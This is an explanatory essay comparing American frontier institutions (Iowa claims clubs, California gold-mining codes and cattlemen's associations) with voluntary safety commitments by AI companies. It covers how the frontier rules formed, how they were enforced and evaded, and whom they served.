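# What American claims clubs, mining codes and range customs suggest about voluntary AI safety commitments

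## What rules did settlers make before the law arrived, and why compare them with AI promises?

During the nineteenth century, Americans moved onto land in the Midwest and the West faster than the federal government could sell it to them. Farmers, gold miners and cattlemen occupied land they had no legal title to and made their own rules about who could hold which piece. These were customary rules, meaning that people made and enforced them without a statute. Some later became federal law, and others collapsed within a few years. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems have also made safety promises that no law required, and the history of the settlers' rules offers one way to study when such promises hold.

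### How the government sold land

Most of this land was in the public domain, meaning that the US government owned it and had not yet sold or granted it. The government had obtained it from the older states, through treaties with foreign powers, and by buying it from Native American tribes. It sent surveyors to the land before selling any of it.

Under the Land Ordinance of 1785, surveyors laid a square grid over the country. *Property Rights to Frontier Land and Minerals* (2018), by the economist Gary Libecap, describes townships of six miles by six, each containing 36 sections that buyers could take whole or in halves and quarters. A section is a square mile, or 640 acres, so a quarter section is 160 acres, a figure that recurs throughout American land law. The older method traced boundaries along natural features and led to frequent disputes. Libecap cites an estimate that the grid raised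 land values by 23 percent compared with that method.

After the survey, an official auctioned the land tract by tract, selling each to the highest bidder and passing quickly over those that drew no interest, as *History of Public Land Law Development* (Gates, 1968) explains. Land that had been put up for auction counted as "offered", and anyone could then buy what remained at a fixed minimum price, which was $2.00 an acre in 1800. From 1812 a federal bureau called the General Land Office ran the system.

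In April 1820, Congress passed *An Act making further provision for the sale of the public lands*, which lowered the minimum price to $1.25 an acre and ended sales on credit. People could now buy as little as 80 acres, for $100 in cash at the minimum price. A winning bidder who failed to pay on the day lost the tract and could buy nothing else at that sale.

Land auctions seemed to serve both settlement and revenue, as the National Park Service notes in *The Story of BLM*, a history of the Bureau of Land Management. But a family that arrived early might clear fields and build a cabin on land not yet offered for sale, and a stranger could then outbid them for it.

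In law that family were trespassers, usually called squatters, who settled on the public domain before having legal title to it. In March 1807 Congress had passed *An Act to Prevent Settlements being made on Lands Ceded* to the United States, which barred anyone from settling on such land, surveying it or marking a boundary on its trees until the law allowed it. Offenders forfeited any claim, and the president could use the army to remove them. People already living there could apply to stay on up to 320 acres if they signed a declaration that they claimed no right to the land. Anyone still there without permission three months after receiving notice risked a $100 fine and up to six months in prison. The legal website Justia's summary of a later Supreme Court case over land in Louisiana describes people who occupied federal land there before the survey as trespassers.

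The government seldom carried out these threats. In the published documents, Gates found only one action under the 1807 act, and it allowed 408 settlers west of the Pearl River to stay. When President Madison announced in 1815 that he would expel people living illegally on public land in Indiana, the outcry led Congress to quickly legalize their settlements. By Gates's count, Congress had passed 39 special acts by 1837 that forgave squatters and gave them preemption, a settler's legal right to buy the land he occupied at the minimum price, ahead of other buyers. Congress made that right permanent in 1841. A squatter in the 1830s was therefore breaking the law with a fair chance of pardon, but had no assurance that the pardon would come before the land was auctioned.

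### Three sets of customary rules

Farmers responded by forming claims clubs, associations that recorded their members' land claims and defended them until the government sold the land. The clubs grew out of informal understandings. In 1833 the head of the General Land Office reported that settlers made it a point of honor not to bid against one another, and he thought it futile to try to stop them. According to Gates, the clubs became formal bodies, with constitutions and elected officers, between 1824 and 1836. In 1839 the Claim Association of Johnson County, Iowa, adopted its *Constitution and Laws for the Government of the Citizens of Johnson County*, under which a member who refused to obey the association's court lost his membership. Outsiders who bid on a settler's farm could face violence.

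Gold miners in California had almost no mining law to follow. The rush followed a discovery in January 1848. A few weeks later the American military commander, who had not yet heard of the gold, abolished the Mexican mining rules and put nothing in their place. Congress passed no law for the goldfields until 1866. The economic historians Karen Clay and Gavin Wright describe this period in a chapter of Cole and Ostrom's *Property in Land and Other Resources* (2012). Miners in each locality, called a mining district, met and adopted a mining code, written rules that limited the size of claims. Nearly every code contained a work requirement, under which a claim lapsed if its holder stopped working it for a set time. Another miner could then lawfully take it over, a practice known as claim jumping.

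Federal land law did not suit cattle ranching on the Great Plains in the 1870s and 1880s. The Homestead Act of 1862 offered a settler up to 160 acres. *The Assignment of Property Rights on the Western Frontier* (Libecap, 2006) reports that a ranch commonly needed 10,000 acres or more, because one cow required at least 25 acres of dry pasture. Cattlemen relied instead on range rights, which were customary rights to graze a stretch of public land. Other cattlemen respected these rights, though federal law did not recognize them. The limits of a range were often vague, as *Roundups on Wyoming's Open Range* recounts, and herds mixed until the ranchers sorted them at the roundup. Ranchers' associations organized the roundups and decided who got the mavericks, unbranded animals whose ownership nobody could prove. Congress outlawed fences around public land in 1885, and the U.S. Code allowed the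 president to use military force to destroy them.

| | Claims clubs | Mining districts | Cattlemen's associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | Farmland | Gold and other minerals | Pasture and unbranded cattle |
| Main decades | 1820s to 1850s | 1840s to 1870s | 1870s and 1880s |
| Who made the rules | Settlers in one neighborhood or county | Miners at a local meeting, with or without claims of their own | Ranchers already on the range |
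| What a member gained | A chance to buy his farm at the minimum price | Sole use of a claim for as long as he worked it | A range that other ranchers respected, and a share in the roundup |
| Main penalty | Expulsion for members, threats or violence for rival bidders | Loss of the claim | Exclusion from the association and its roundup |

Some scholars treat all of these as one institution. The political scientist Ilia Murtazashvili, in *The Political Economy of the American Frontier* (2013), uses the name "claim clubs" for the organizations of farmers, miners, loggers and ranchers alike, and regards them as informal governments that stood in for the state. Clay and Wright distinguish the miners from the rest. Gold miners were racing for a few rich deposits, and most expected to abandon one hole and try another, so they did little to shut out newcomers. In an earlier paper, *Order Without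 Law* (2004), Clay and Wright found that the codes gave as much attention to the rights of claim jumpers as to those of claim holders, and that the result in practice was chronic insecurity and much litigation. A lesson from the goldfields may therefore not apply to the prairie, and anyone who appeals to "the frontier" has to say which part they mean.

### Custom, code and statute

A property rule determines who may use a thing and who must keep off it, and usually also whether the holder may sell it and what would cause the holder to lose it. Libecap stresses that the rule affects behavior by determining who makes the decisions about a resource and who bears their costs and receives their benefits. For example, a rancher might keep cattle off a pasture in summer to save the grass for winter. Without a rule, a neighbor's herd eats the grass in autumn and the rancher gains nothing by saving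 it. If the neighbors respect the rancher's range, the grass is still there in winter.

People may follow such a rule as a custom, a practice that each person follows because he expects others to. In the California diggings of 1849, a tool left in a hole showed that the miner was still working there, and other miners stayed out. Nobody had voted for this rule, and one miner wrote that it rested on the "silent consent of all". In *Hayek & Cowboys* (2005), the legal scholar Andrew Morriss applies the economist Friedrich Hayek's theory of law to the West. He describes customary rules as mostly "grown, not made", meaning that they develop as people deal with one another repeatedly, learn what to expect, and begin to plan around it.

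A written code is a text that a group deliberately adopts, usually at a meeting. Codes did not replace custom in the goldfields. Most early codes were short and left out basic matters, and Clay and Wright conclude that miners understood them as additions to what everybody already knew. Clay and Wright also object to calling the codes contracts. A contract binds the people who sign it, whereas a mining code applied to every miner in the district, including men who arrived a year after the meeting.

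A legislature makes a statute, and courts and officials enforce it on everyone within their territory. In Wyoming, ranchers' associations had some control over cattlemen who wanted a place in the roundup, but none over homesteaders, who didn't need one. Morriss shows that when the ranchers used their political power to turn association rules into territorial law, they extended their control to people who had never joined the associations.

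### The comparison with AI companies

A voluntary AI commitment is a public promise about safety that an AI company makes without being legally required to. It may be a safety framework, which is a published policy on which capabilities of its models (trained AI systems) the company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. It may include a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if stated safeguards are not in place. As on the frontier, competitors in a fast-moving field accept limits before the law sets them. The resemblance is closest when several companies sign the same pledge. A framework that one company writes and can change on its own has no real counterpart in the mining districts, where a meeting adopted one code for everyone.

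The main difference is that settlers' rules divided up a resource, while AI safety promises limit harm that may fall on everyone. A miner who left his neighbor's claim alone could expect the neighbor to do the same, and he kept the gold he dug, so obeying the rules served his own interest. A company may lack that reason to keep its promise, because when it holds back a dangerous model, it bears the loss from the delay, while much of the benefit goes to its rivals and to people who have never used its products.

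The scholars who studied these customs wrote about land, minerals and cattle, so any lesson for AI is an inference that has to be checked against what the companies have done. It is a coincidence that the industry calls its most capable models "frontier AI", and the shared word doesn't support the inference.

There is some precedent for applying frontier lessons to the control of harm. Libecap wrote the 2006 study with overfishing and air pollution in mind, and cites a worldwide survey that found tradable permits in use in 75 cases of fisheries management and nine of air pollution control. Such permits divide a harm into parts, so that each holder may pollute up to a limit and can sell the right to do so. The later study is less encouraging. In it, Libecap observes that property rights are harder to define and enforce over air, water and fish than over land and minerals, and that government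 ownership or regulation is more common for the former. If the risks of AI are more like dirty air than like a gold claim, the companies will probably find it harder to control them by custom than the miners did with their claims.

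## How did gold miners make rules, and why did they mostly keep them?

When the California gold rush began in 1848, miners had no claims to protect. In May of that year a San Francisco newspaper, the *Californian*, reported that people took whatever gold they could "without regard to claims". In October Walter Colton saw a man strike gold while digging a hole for a tent pole, and as soon as the news got out, about forty people were digging around the spot with picks. The legal historian Andrea McDowell, who retells these accounts in a chapter of Cole and Ostrom's book, concludes that in some places a miner had no exclusive right even to the two or three yards he was standing on. Within about two years, miners across the region were meeting to vote on written rules.

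### From open ground to measured claims

In other diggings, a miner could already keep people out of the hole he had dug. In the summer of 1848 a Mormon miner, Robert Petch, and his partner took $398 from one hole on their last day in the mines, then sold the right to it for $150. The buyer must have expected other men to leave it alone. That year miners also began leaving a tool in a hole to keep their right to it. McDowell found no source explaining how the custom began, but thinks it honored the miner's labor. Some holes yielded nothing until they were 12 feet deep, and nobody would readily accept a rule that let a stranger take the hole at that point.

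McDowell compares an early claim to an armchair in a busy Starbucks. A customer doesn't own the chair but can keep it while sitting in it, and can leave a coat on the seat to hold it while fetching another coffee. If the customer is gone too long, someone else moves the coat and sits down, and this happens sooner when the café is crowded.

Some arrangements from 1848 did not last. The economist John Umbeck (1977), in *The California Gold Rush*, describes a company of soldiers who agreed to share tools and food while each man kept the gold he dug. When one found a rich spot, the others had reason to dig beside him before it ran out. The men spied on one another and crowded together, and miners soon gave up this kind of agreement. Groups of two to four men who shared a cradle, a rocking wooden box for washing gold out of gravel, did better by dividing the gold equally, except that the finder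 kept any nugget above half an ounce. Such a nugget was worth $8 or more and was easy to hide, and Umbeck suggests that the exception spared the partners from watching one another.

As the goldfields grew crowded, miners needed measured claims. By Umbeck's figures, California had between 5,000 and 10,000 miners at the end of 1848, and its total population reached about 107,000 a year later. Before there were codes, miners left each man four to ten feet for his hole, depending on how rich the ground was and how many people wanted it. The first codes set claims at roughly that size, between 10 by 10 and 15 by 15 feet.

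A miner who arrived in 1849 later described how one new camp made rules. For about a week everyone dug where he liked. Then two men found themselves digging close together and quarreled over how large a claim could be. A few days later, friends of one of them asked the whole camp, by then fifty or more men, to meet in the evening. The miners elected a chairman, set the boundaries of a district about three miles long and two miles wide, and allowed each man a claim of a fixed size.

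A majority decided every question, and men without claims could usually vote, which could hurt the earliest arrivals. On one river bar, a bank of gravel beside the water, the first miners had taken generous claims, but newcomers soon outnumbered them and voted to cut every claim to forty feet. All the miners then chose claims in order of arrival until none remained, and a large crowd still went without.

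### What the codes required

Clay and Wright collected 147 codes that miners adopted between 1849 and 1880, about 30 percent of all the codes from the period. They looked most closely at the 52 codes from 1850 to 1852.

| Subject of the rule | Codes that covered it, out of 52 |
|---|---|
| Size of a claim | 52 |
| Number of claims a miner could hold by occupying them | 47 |
| Work requirement | 42 |
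| A recorder to keep a list of claims | 42 |
| Sale or transfer of a claim | 36 |
| How to mark a claim | 30 |
| How to settle disputes | 24 |
| Extra ground for a discoverer | 10 |
| Restrictions on foreign miners | 8 |
| What counts as abandoning a claim | 4 |
| How to change the rules | 1 |

Forty-two of these codes required a miner to work his claim, but only four defined when he had abandoned it, and fewer than half included a way to settle disputes. Only one code had a procedure for changing the rules, but miners changed them anyway. In December 1850, miners at Gold Mountain in Nevada County let claim holders leave their ground idle until the following April, without even a tool on it. Within a year they had adopted much stricter rules, which required a miner to record his claim by October 1851 or lose it, and to mark it with a center stake two feet long, driven at least halfway into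 the ground.

The work requirement also varied. *The Extralegal Origins of First Possession*, which draws on 128 codes from 1850 to 1867, reports that the Springfield District required work on one day in three during the mining season. The Jamestown District gave a miner three days after taking his claim to dig a ditch on it a foot wide and a foot deep. At Jackass Gulch, whose code Umbeck reprints, a miner lost his claim if he stayed away for five days without a good reason once there was enough water to work it, and a jury of five settled disputes over who held a claim. Work rules like these kept a man from holding idle ground in the hope of selling it, while still leaving him time to buy supplies or look for gold elsewhere.

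On September 6, 1851, for example, miners in Tuolumne County adopted a code of nine articles for Poverty Hill, Yorktown and Chili Camp. According to Clay and Wright's summary, two articles limited the size of a claim, and two limited how many claims a miner could hold. One set a strict procedure for marking the ground. Two required the holder to be present and working whenever there was water, which miners needed to wash gold out of the dirt. Another made an exception for anyone who discovered a new lead, or deposit. The remaining article covered claims along a ditch or ravine that miners had worked before, where digging a ditch could count as enough work to hold the claim.

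Seven of the nine articles therefore restricted the claim holder or imposed duties on him. Clay and Wright read the code as a statement of what a larger group, including men still looking for a claim, could expect from those who had one. They observe that this is hardly a pledge by property owners to protect one another.

### Four explanations

Scholars have explained these rules in four main ways, and which explanation is right affects what we can learn about AI companies from the goldfields. If the rules came from miners' shared beliefs, another group might make similar rules by agreeing on what is fair. But if the rules depended on shallow gold and cheap tools, they may not work in an industry that needs expensive equipment.

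Umbeck offered an economic explanation. Agreements about land take time and effort, because people must meet, bargain over who gets what, and then punish trespassers. In 1848, a miner who felt crowded could more easily move upstream. As more miners arrived, good ground became scarce, and the gain from keeping others off it grew faster than the effort an agreement required. The timing fits, since Umbeck found no agreements from 1848 that assigned ground to individuals, but many from 1849 onward. However, he looked only for explicit agreements, and by custom a miner could already hold a hole in 1848 by leaving his tools in it.

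In a 1981 book, Umbeck argued that the codes gave each miner about what he would have won by fighting. Suppose that a miner earns $20 a day and could spend one day driving a neighbor off a strip of ground. He gains by fighting only if the strip is worth more than $20 to him, so he would stop taking ground when the next strip was worth just $20. If all miners can work this out beforehand, they can vote for the claim size that fighting would have produced and spend the days mining instead. *Invasion, Self-Defense and Third-Party Enforcement* (Kimbrough 2011) points out that, by this reasoning, men who fight equally well should have claims of the same size where gold is evenly spread, and smaller claims where the ground is richer.

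Majority voting fits this theory because, if everyone were an equally good shot, the larger group would also win a battle. The vote to shrink claims on the crowded river bar fits it too. Claims also tended to be larger on poorer ground, which is consistent with the theory, but miners there would have needed larger claims anyway to make a living.

McDowell reviews several objections to Umbeck's theory, including one from the economists Richard Zerbe and Leigh Anderson, who pointed out that Americans almost never fought one another over claims. This counts only weakly against the theory, since Umbeck's miners agree in order to avoid fighting. McDowell's own objection is stronger. Nearly every miner carried a gun, so a miner who fought might lose his life, and he couldn't weigh that against a day's digging. Without that comparison, the theory no longer predicts any particular claim size.

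Clay and Wright objected that much of Umbeck's evidence is too late, and McDowell agrees. Two-thirds of the codes Umbeck used date from after the gold rush proper, which McDowell takes to have ended in 1852. By 1857 some codes allowed claims a hundred yards square, and water cost so much that many of these claims were not worth working. A code from that period is weak evidence of how men divided rich ground in 1849.

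Zerbe and Anderson (2001), in *Culture and Fairness in the Development of Institutions*, argue that miners relied on shared ideas of fairness as cultural focal points, which are solutions that people settle on because each expects the others to think of them too. Most American miners already believed in equality, respect for property and reward in proportion to work, and they were used to electing officials and accepting a majority vote. A newcomer could therefore recognize a code as fair even if he had missed the meeting that adopted it.

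The miners did appeal to fairness. In 1852 the miners and settlers of Spring Valley urged others not to approve new claims for men who already had enough, for fear that a mining aristocracy would arise. However, McDowell argues that ideas of fairness are too vague to have produced these particular rules. People in the eastern states thought ordinary private property was fair, and it let an owner buy as much land as he liked and leave it unused. The miners had grown up with that system but chose a very different one.

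McDowell also does not accept that talk about the rights of labor shows what caused the rules. In 1849 a rich man could do little with his money in the diggings, because wages were high and no machine worked better than the simple equipment miners already had. Miners who wrote that labor had the upper hand were describing what they saw. McDowell does allow that principle played a part in whether a camp limited each miner to one claim or let him buy more.

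McDowell herself argues that small, temporary claims arise wherever many people can reach gold near the surface with simple tools. She tests this by looking at gold rushes in places where people knew nothing of California.

In the Brazilian Amazon in the 1980s, miners working by hand held claims of about five meters by five, and those with motor pumps held claims of about ten by ten. A miner could lose a claim he wasn't working. The anthropologist David Cleary, who spent two years among them, found very little fighting over claims, although neighbors often argued about boundaries. These miners never wrote their rules down or voted on them.

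Miners rushed to the village of Kwetana in Benin after a gold discovery in 1993. Whoever first worked a shaft there held it as long as he kept mining. If he abandoned it and another man struck gold, he could not take it back, though the other mine owners might ask the new holder to pay him something. In 1999 the government introduced licenses, which the miners ignored. In Papua New Guinea, about eight thousand people reached Mount Kare within five months of news of gold in 1988 and dug holes six to ten feet square. Nobody made a good record of their rules, so we can learn little from this case.

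American culture doesn't easily explain these similarities. But McDowell acknowledges that scholars have studied only a few of the hundreds of gold rushes of the past century. Ancient Egypt, where gold mining was a royal monopoly, had a very different system. Nineteenth-century miners in Australia and Canada had similar claims, but they borrowed the idea from California.

California's own rules may have been partly borrowed too. Mexican mining law also made a miner's title depend on continued work, and Clay and Wright cite two lawyers of the 1860s, Henry Halleck and Gregory Yale, who traced the codes to it. Mexicans were a minority at the early meetings but knew more about mining than most others there. The work requirement could have come from them as well as from the nature of the gold. Mexican influence would not explain the small size of the claims, which the miners' holes had determined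 before the meetings began.

Clay and Wright start from the race for a few rich deposits, in which a miner had to dig to learn whether his claim was rich. If one claim in twenty is rich and testing a claim takes a week, a miner has a 19 in 20 chance each week of holding poor ground and soon wanting another place to dig. A work requirement, under which idle claims lapse, lets him try ground that earlier arrivals could otherwise keep. His own claim becomes less secure, but he gets more chances to find a rich one.

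Clay and Wright put this argument into a game-theoretic model, which works out what each person will do given what he expects the others to do. It looks for an equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only his own behavior. Kimbrough explains that their model has an equilibrium in which miners jump claims and bystanders do not defend other people's. A miner tolerates claim jumping because he wants to be free to do it himself, and because he has little reason to lose a day's digging to defend another man's claim. The model is deliberately simple. It shows that such a system can be stable, but not that the miners reasoned this way.

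Kimbrough reached a similar result with a computer simulation. Simulated miners searched a grid, each following a fixed policy on whether to invade other claims, defend his own and help defend his neighbors'. The more successful policies became more common over time. Property was less secure when the resource was concentrated in a few places, and much less secure when it was scarce. Miners rarely defended other people's claims, whatever the conditions. The simulation supports the logic of the race but adds no evidence about California.

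The codes fit this account well. Clay and Wright report that claim jumping was the most common way to acquire a claim. McCurdy (1976), in *Stephen J. Field and Public Land Law Development in California, 1850-1866*, reports that the districts limited the rights of early claimants because some prospectors had tried to hold enormous tracts and rent them out. No detailed record survives of how claim holders and newcomers bargained at the meetings, so Clay and Wright infer it from the resulting rules.

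Other evidence suggests that miners expected to keep their claims. Umbeck notes that they spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on ditches and other works that might not pay for months or years, and that some claims sold for thousands. People are unlikely to have paid such sums for ground they expected to lose. A miner's claim may have been fairly safe as long as he kept working it, but he could lose it if he stopped.

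McDowell's comparison best explains why claims were small and temporary, and Clay and Wright best explain why a miner would vote for a rule under which he could lose his own ground. Their accounts fit together because shallow gold in unpredictable places made mining a race. Shared ideas of fairness probably helped miners agree quickly and accept a vote. Umbeck's point about scarcity helps explain why the meetings began in 1849, but his claim that the codes copied the results of fighting has the weakest support.

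### Why miners kept the rules

The early mining camps had no police, so a miner who broke the rules had little to fear from the state. McDowell (2004), in *Real Property, Spontaneous Order, and Norms in the Gold Mines*, used the camps' history to test the economist Robert Sugden's theory that people will follow some rules without any threat of punishment, because doing so saves everyone from damaging confrontations. From eyewitness accounts, McDowell concludes that the system was stable because miners expected a claim's holder to stand up for his rights under the code, not because they feared their neighbors' disapproval. When miners disagreed about a rule, they took the dispute to arbitrators and accepted the decision, so nobody had to enforce it.

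Cleary's explanation for the peace in Brazil is partly similar, though neither of its two reasons can be verified. The first is that a man who seized a claim would have had to injure its holder badly and then face the holder's friends and relatives. The second, which McDowell also reports in Cole and Ostrom's book, is that laborers would have refused to work for the thief, stores would have denied him credit, and neighbors would not have lent him fuel. Sugden's theory does not rely on such punishments by the community.

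Stewart (2009), in *Cooperation when N is large*, gives more weight to the community. In the model, upholding property rights takes time away from mining, so a miner contributes only if there are social norms of cooperation. The model predicts that these norms work less well in large camps and in camps where labor is more productive. Letters, diaries and memoirs from 25 camps in California, Colorado and Montana supported both predictions.

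This conflicts with McDowell's conclusion about norms, but the two studies may partly concern different behavior. A miner could leave an occupied claim alone just to avoid a fight with its holder. He would need a stronger reason to stop digging and help somebody else, especially when the digging is good and he has the most to lose by stopping.

Accounts also differ on how peaceful the diggings were. In July 1848 the military governor, Richard Mason, visited the mines, reported no thefts or robberies, and was surprised that things remained so quiet. McDowell finds almost no fighting among Americans over claims, though they did drive Native, Spanish-speaking and Chinese miners away by force. *The Extralegal Origins of First Possession* says that bloodshed occurred "with some regularity" in the absence of law, but that miners more often cooperated. Neither source counts violent disputes, so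 it is hard to know how exceptional they were.

Even when miners kept the peace, they could disagree about what the rules required. Districts, and later courts, had to decide what counted as work and whether illness or a lack of water excused a miner who had stopped. These questions contributed to the litigation that Clay and Wright describe. To get his claim back, a miner had to show both that he had been there first and that he had met the work requirement.

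### Where the rules weakened

Miners evaded the limit of one claim per person more than any other rule. Many codes let a miner take only one claim by staking unoccupied ground, but allowed him to buy others if he hired someone to work them. A group of friends could therefore stake several claims and pretend to sell them to one another. According to McDowell, miners at Warren Hill tried to stop this by requiring a buyer to have paid in good faith and to produce a bill of sale that stated the price and had at least one witness.

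Other groups invented partners. The codes let a company meet the work requirement for all its members' claims by digging on one claim at a time, so a company could take extra ground in the name of a man who did not exist. If anyone asked about him, the company could say he was away on an errand. At Warren Hill, the recorder had to refuse a claim for an absent partner unless someone swore that the partnership was real.

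Miners tolerated some evasions. An employer limited to one claim could buy a second in his worker's name, and people generally thought this was within the spirit of the rules. The worker could have kept the claim for himself, but a contemporary who wrote as Dame Shirley reported that this seldom happened. Most hired men preferred a sure $6 a day to the risk that the claim would prove worthless. Miners were less tolerant of a man who openly held several claims. The miner Pringle Shaw and his partner jumped one of the claims of a man known to have three or four, confident that their neighbors would let them keep it.

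By 1853, according to the miner James Carson, the great majority of camps let miners buy as many claims as they wanted. Newcomers found all the ground taken and had to work for wages. But McDowell regards the limit on how many claims a miner could hold as the only rule that evasion seriously weakened. Nobody monopolized a district, because nobody had enough money to buy one, and anyone who had would soon have lost the money on poor ground.

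Officials could evade the limit more easily than ordinary miners could. In *Mining Camp Democracy*, Limbaugh (2022) checked the rules against thousands of claim records from two gold camps outside California. At Boise Basin in Idaho, ordinary miners averaged 1.5 claims each between 1862 and 1865, while the district recorders averaged 23. In Beaverhead County, Montana, the averages were 3.5 and 21. A recorder knew where prospectors were staking claims, and nobody checked his books unless a dispute arose.

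One Montana recorder, Leonard Gridley, held claims on 113 lodes, or veins of ore, in a single district. He later sold his claims in New York for $15,000. The code for Gridley's district has not survived, but codes in the region commonly allowed one lode claim per miner. The camps there had copied their rules largely from California, and outside investors were already buying claims. Gridley's holdings show how little a limit meant when the person who kept the list of claims wanted to exceed it, though they aren't evidence of how honest California's recorders had been in 1850.

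McDowell finds that river mining did not regulate itself as small claims did, and that it produced a great deal of litigation. To reach gold in a riverbed, miners formed companies and diverted the whole river, which might take years. Quarrels over an ordinary claim involved two neighbors, but a diverted river affected companies upstream and downstream as well as individual miners on the banks, with far more money at stake.

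Customary payments to a discoverer were fragile too. In Brazil, the prospector who set off a gold rush became its *dono*, or owner. He marked out claims for the first arrivals, who usually paid him about 10 percent of what they earned. Miners who came later and dug farther away felt less obliged to him, and the latest arrivals refused to pay. Soon everyone stopped paying, and the *dono* became an ordinary miner.

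At the start of the California rush, John Sutter, whose workers found the first gold, had no legal title to the site, but he and his partner asked miners for up to half of what they dug there. Umbeck found from the miners' diaries that they did pay something. The demand later fell to a third. In the summer of 1848 a party from Oregon refused to pay at all, and the fee ended.

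## Whom did the claims clubs protect?

In most mining camps, men without claims could vote on the rules, but the farmers of Johnson County, Iowa, let only residents who already held claims vote on changes to their rules. Miners could carry their gold away as they dug it, while farmers' fields and buildings stayed on land that the government would later auction. A claims club therefore had to defend its members' land for months or years and then protect their claims at the auction.

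Historians disagree about who benefited. Some describe farmers protecting their homes, while others describe speculators, who claimed land to resell it at a profit. Much of the evidence comes from Iowa, where the registers of three clubs survive.

### The rules in Johnson County

In May 1838 the sheriff of Johnson County counted 237 squatters there, on land that the Sauk and Fox nations had ceded by treaty the year before. The next winter a law placed Iowa's territorial capital in the county, and the settlers feared that speculators would follow. *In Defense of Claims* (Battell, 1939) reports that nearly every settler in the county attended the meeting that founded the Claim Association of Johnson County on March 9, 1839. Its constitution has 282 signatures, including that of the territorial governor, Robert Lucas. Most of the members were legally trespassers, but they elected the sheriff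 as their first president.

Any white man over eighteen could join the club by signing the rules. To make a claim, he marked its lines with stakes or cuts on trees, put his initials at each corner, and gave a written description to the recorder within ten days. William Harris's 320-acre claim, for example, ran a mile south from an oak tree to a stake, half a mile west to another stake, a mile north to a bur oak, and back to the start. The recorder charged 25 cents, entered claims in the order he received them, and noted the time of each.

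A member who thought someone had intruded on his land could go to any of seven elected judges. That judge set a time and place and sent the marshals to summon witnesses and enough other judges to form a court of five. The decision was final if three of the five agreed. The court heard only sworn evidence that the territory's own courts would accept. It could ask each side to deposit money for the costs, and a side that refused could lose the case.

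The two marshals enforced the decisions and could call out as many members as they needed. The club expelled any member who defied its laws or its court. An expelled man kept his cabin and fields, but he could no longer count on his neighbors' help if someone tried to take them.

A member could claim up to 480 acres, in as many as three separate pieces. This was three times the 160 acres that federal preemption laws usually let a settler buy. The limit did not cover claims he bought from other members, and if he sold his own claim he could make a new one. A buyer had to state on his honor what he had paid and that he was not buying to evade the limit, but the constitution set no maximum on what he could buy.

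In Johnson County, members who lived outside the county had to spend $50 on improvements to each claim every six months until they moved there or lost the claim. Residents had no such duty, and a man became a resident after two months. A resident could leave 480 acres of prairie untouched until the government sold it, whereas a miner in the goldfields would usually lose his claim if he stopped working it.

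Changing a rule took the votes of three-fifths of the members present at a half-yearly meeting, counting only residents who held claims, but no vote could change the 480-acre limit. The constitution doesn't explain why, but this ban kept the first settlers from voting themselves larger claims and later arrivals from voting to shrink everyone's, as newcomers had done on one crowded river bar in California.

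The club soon had to use its marshals. That November a man named Crawford took over a claim that belonged to William Sturgis, a member, about a mile north of Iowa City. About sixty men surrounded the cabin Crawford was finishing. Sturgis offered to pay for Crawford's work if he would leave, and Crawford refused. The men then took the cabin apart in fifteen minutes. Crawford rebuilt it and moved in with his family. When the settlers came back, he reached an agreement with Sturgis. He later went to court over the claim, without success.

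Battell found a record of only one other punishment, the whipping of Charles Berryhill for claim jumping. In July 1842 the members also pledged not to trade or associate with anyone who refused to respect settlers' claims. Such a boycott was less of a burden on a farmer than a fight, and it could badly hurt an intruder, who would need his neighbors to survive a winter.

### How a club controlled an auction

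The clubs broke federal law when they combined to frighten bidders away from land sales. An act of March 1830 threatened severe punishment for this. In 1838, as Gates recounts in *History of Public Land Law Development*, the land officers Ver Planck Van Antwerp and John Breckenridge read the act aloud before they opened the sale at Burlington, Iowa. A contemporary remembered "a silent smile" on the settlers' faces as they listened.

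Cyrus Sanders, a member of the Johnson County club, described its first auction, held at Dubuque on August 3, 1840. Before the sale, the club elected a bidder and an assistant bidder for the two townships on offer. Members traveled to Dubuque early to make arrangements, and by the time the sale began, the claimants' names were on the plat, the official map of the tracts.

The crier invited the two bidders to stand beside him on the platform. He went through the sections in numerical order, 80 acres at a time. At each tract with a name on it, he brought down his hammer and gave the name to the clerk. The claimants stood silently in a tight semicircle in front of the platform. Afterward they went in two or three at a time to pay and collect their certificates. The crier got through both townships in less than half an hour. Two full townships contain 576 tracts of 80 acres, so he had only about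 three seconds for each, too little for an ordinary auction.

Because one man bid for all the members, neighbors could not compete for each other's farms, and anyone else who bid had to be an outsider. *Institutional Beginnings in a Western State*, Macy's history based largely on the memories of surviving settlers, reports that the man standing nearest was supposed to knock the outsider down before the official could recognize his bid. Some of Macy's witnesses had seen members do this to one bidder and drag him out of the crowd. But outsiders seldom tried to bid, and most sales were quiet.

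A rival who bought a settler's land could not always keep it either. In parts of Iowa where land came onto the market without a public sale, someone could buy a settler's farm at the land office before the settler had the money. The club would then often force the buyer to sign the farm over. Macy's witnesses mentioned tar and feathers among the penalties for breaking a club's rules, and some had seen club members use them. Local histories also describe killings, but Macy could not confirm any.

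A club of this kind is a bidding cartel, a group of buyers who agree not to compete so that the price stays low. Cartels often fail because each member would like the others to do the unpleasant work. In the chapter *The Distributive Politics of Squatters' Rights*, Murtazashvili points out that a settler who helped drive off a rival bidder did not know whether the man was armed or had friends nearby, so it was safer to stay at home and let the neighbors go. Murtazashvili argues that the clubs' written constitutions helped solve this problem because every member knew from them what the others expected and would do.

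The Burlington sale suggests roughly how much the members saved. The club's bidder paid the minimum price of $1.25 an acre for every registered tract whose claimant had the money. Other buyers competed for 11 tracts that no settler had claimed, and the highest price was $2.86 an acre. A quarter section cost $200 at the minimum price and would have cost about $458 at the highest.

The clubs could do little for a member who had no cash. Before the Burlington sale, the hotels were full of moneylenders, and one participant remembered them charging settlers 50 percent. A lender might also buy the land himself and agree to resell it to the settler at a higher price. The 1830 act declared such contracts void, but Gates thinks this harmed the settler, who had almost no legal means of recovering his farm if the lender kept it. The clubs also did not object when absentee investors bought large tracts,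 as long as no member had claimed them.

### Farmers or speculators?

The historian Benjamin Shambaugh, who published the Johnson County club's records in 1894, thought highly of the claims clubs. In *Squatter Constitutions*, he says that nearly every community in early Iowa had one and estimates that there were more than one hundred, though he admits that definite figures are impossible. He says the clubs let honest farmers settle before they could afford to pay for their land, protected their homes and improvements, and fostered "justice, equality, and democracy". As evidence of these values, he notes that the clubs limited how much land a man could claim, settled disputes in regular courts, and did their business in mass meetings.

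The clubs also had critics at the time. In January 1838 Senator John Calhoun told the Senate that, if his information was right, armed men had divided up the Iowa country and were charging newcomers more for permission to settle than the government charged for the land. Macy asked early settlers about this, and they all denied it. But they were describing their own conduct decades later, and few had any reason to confirm the accusation.

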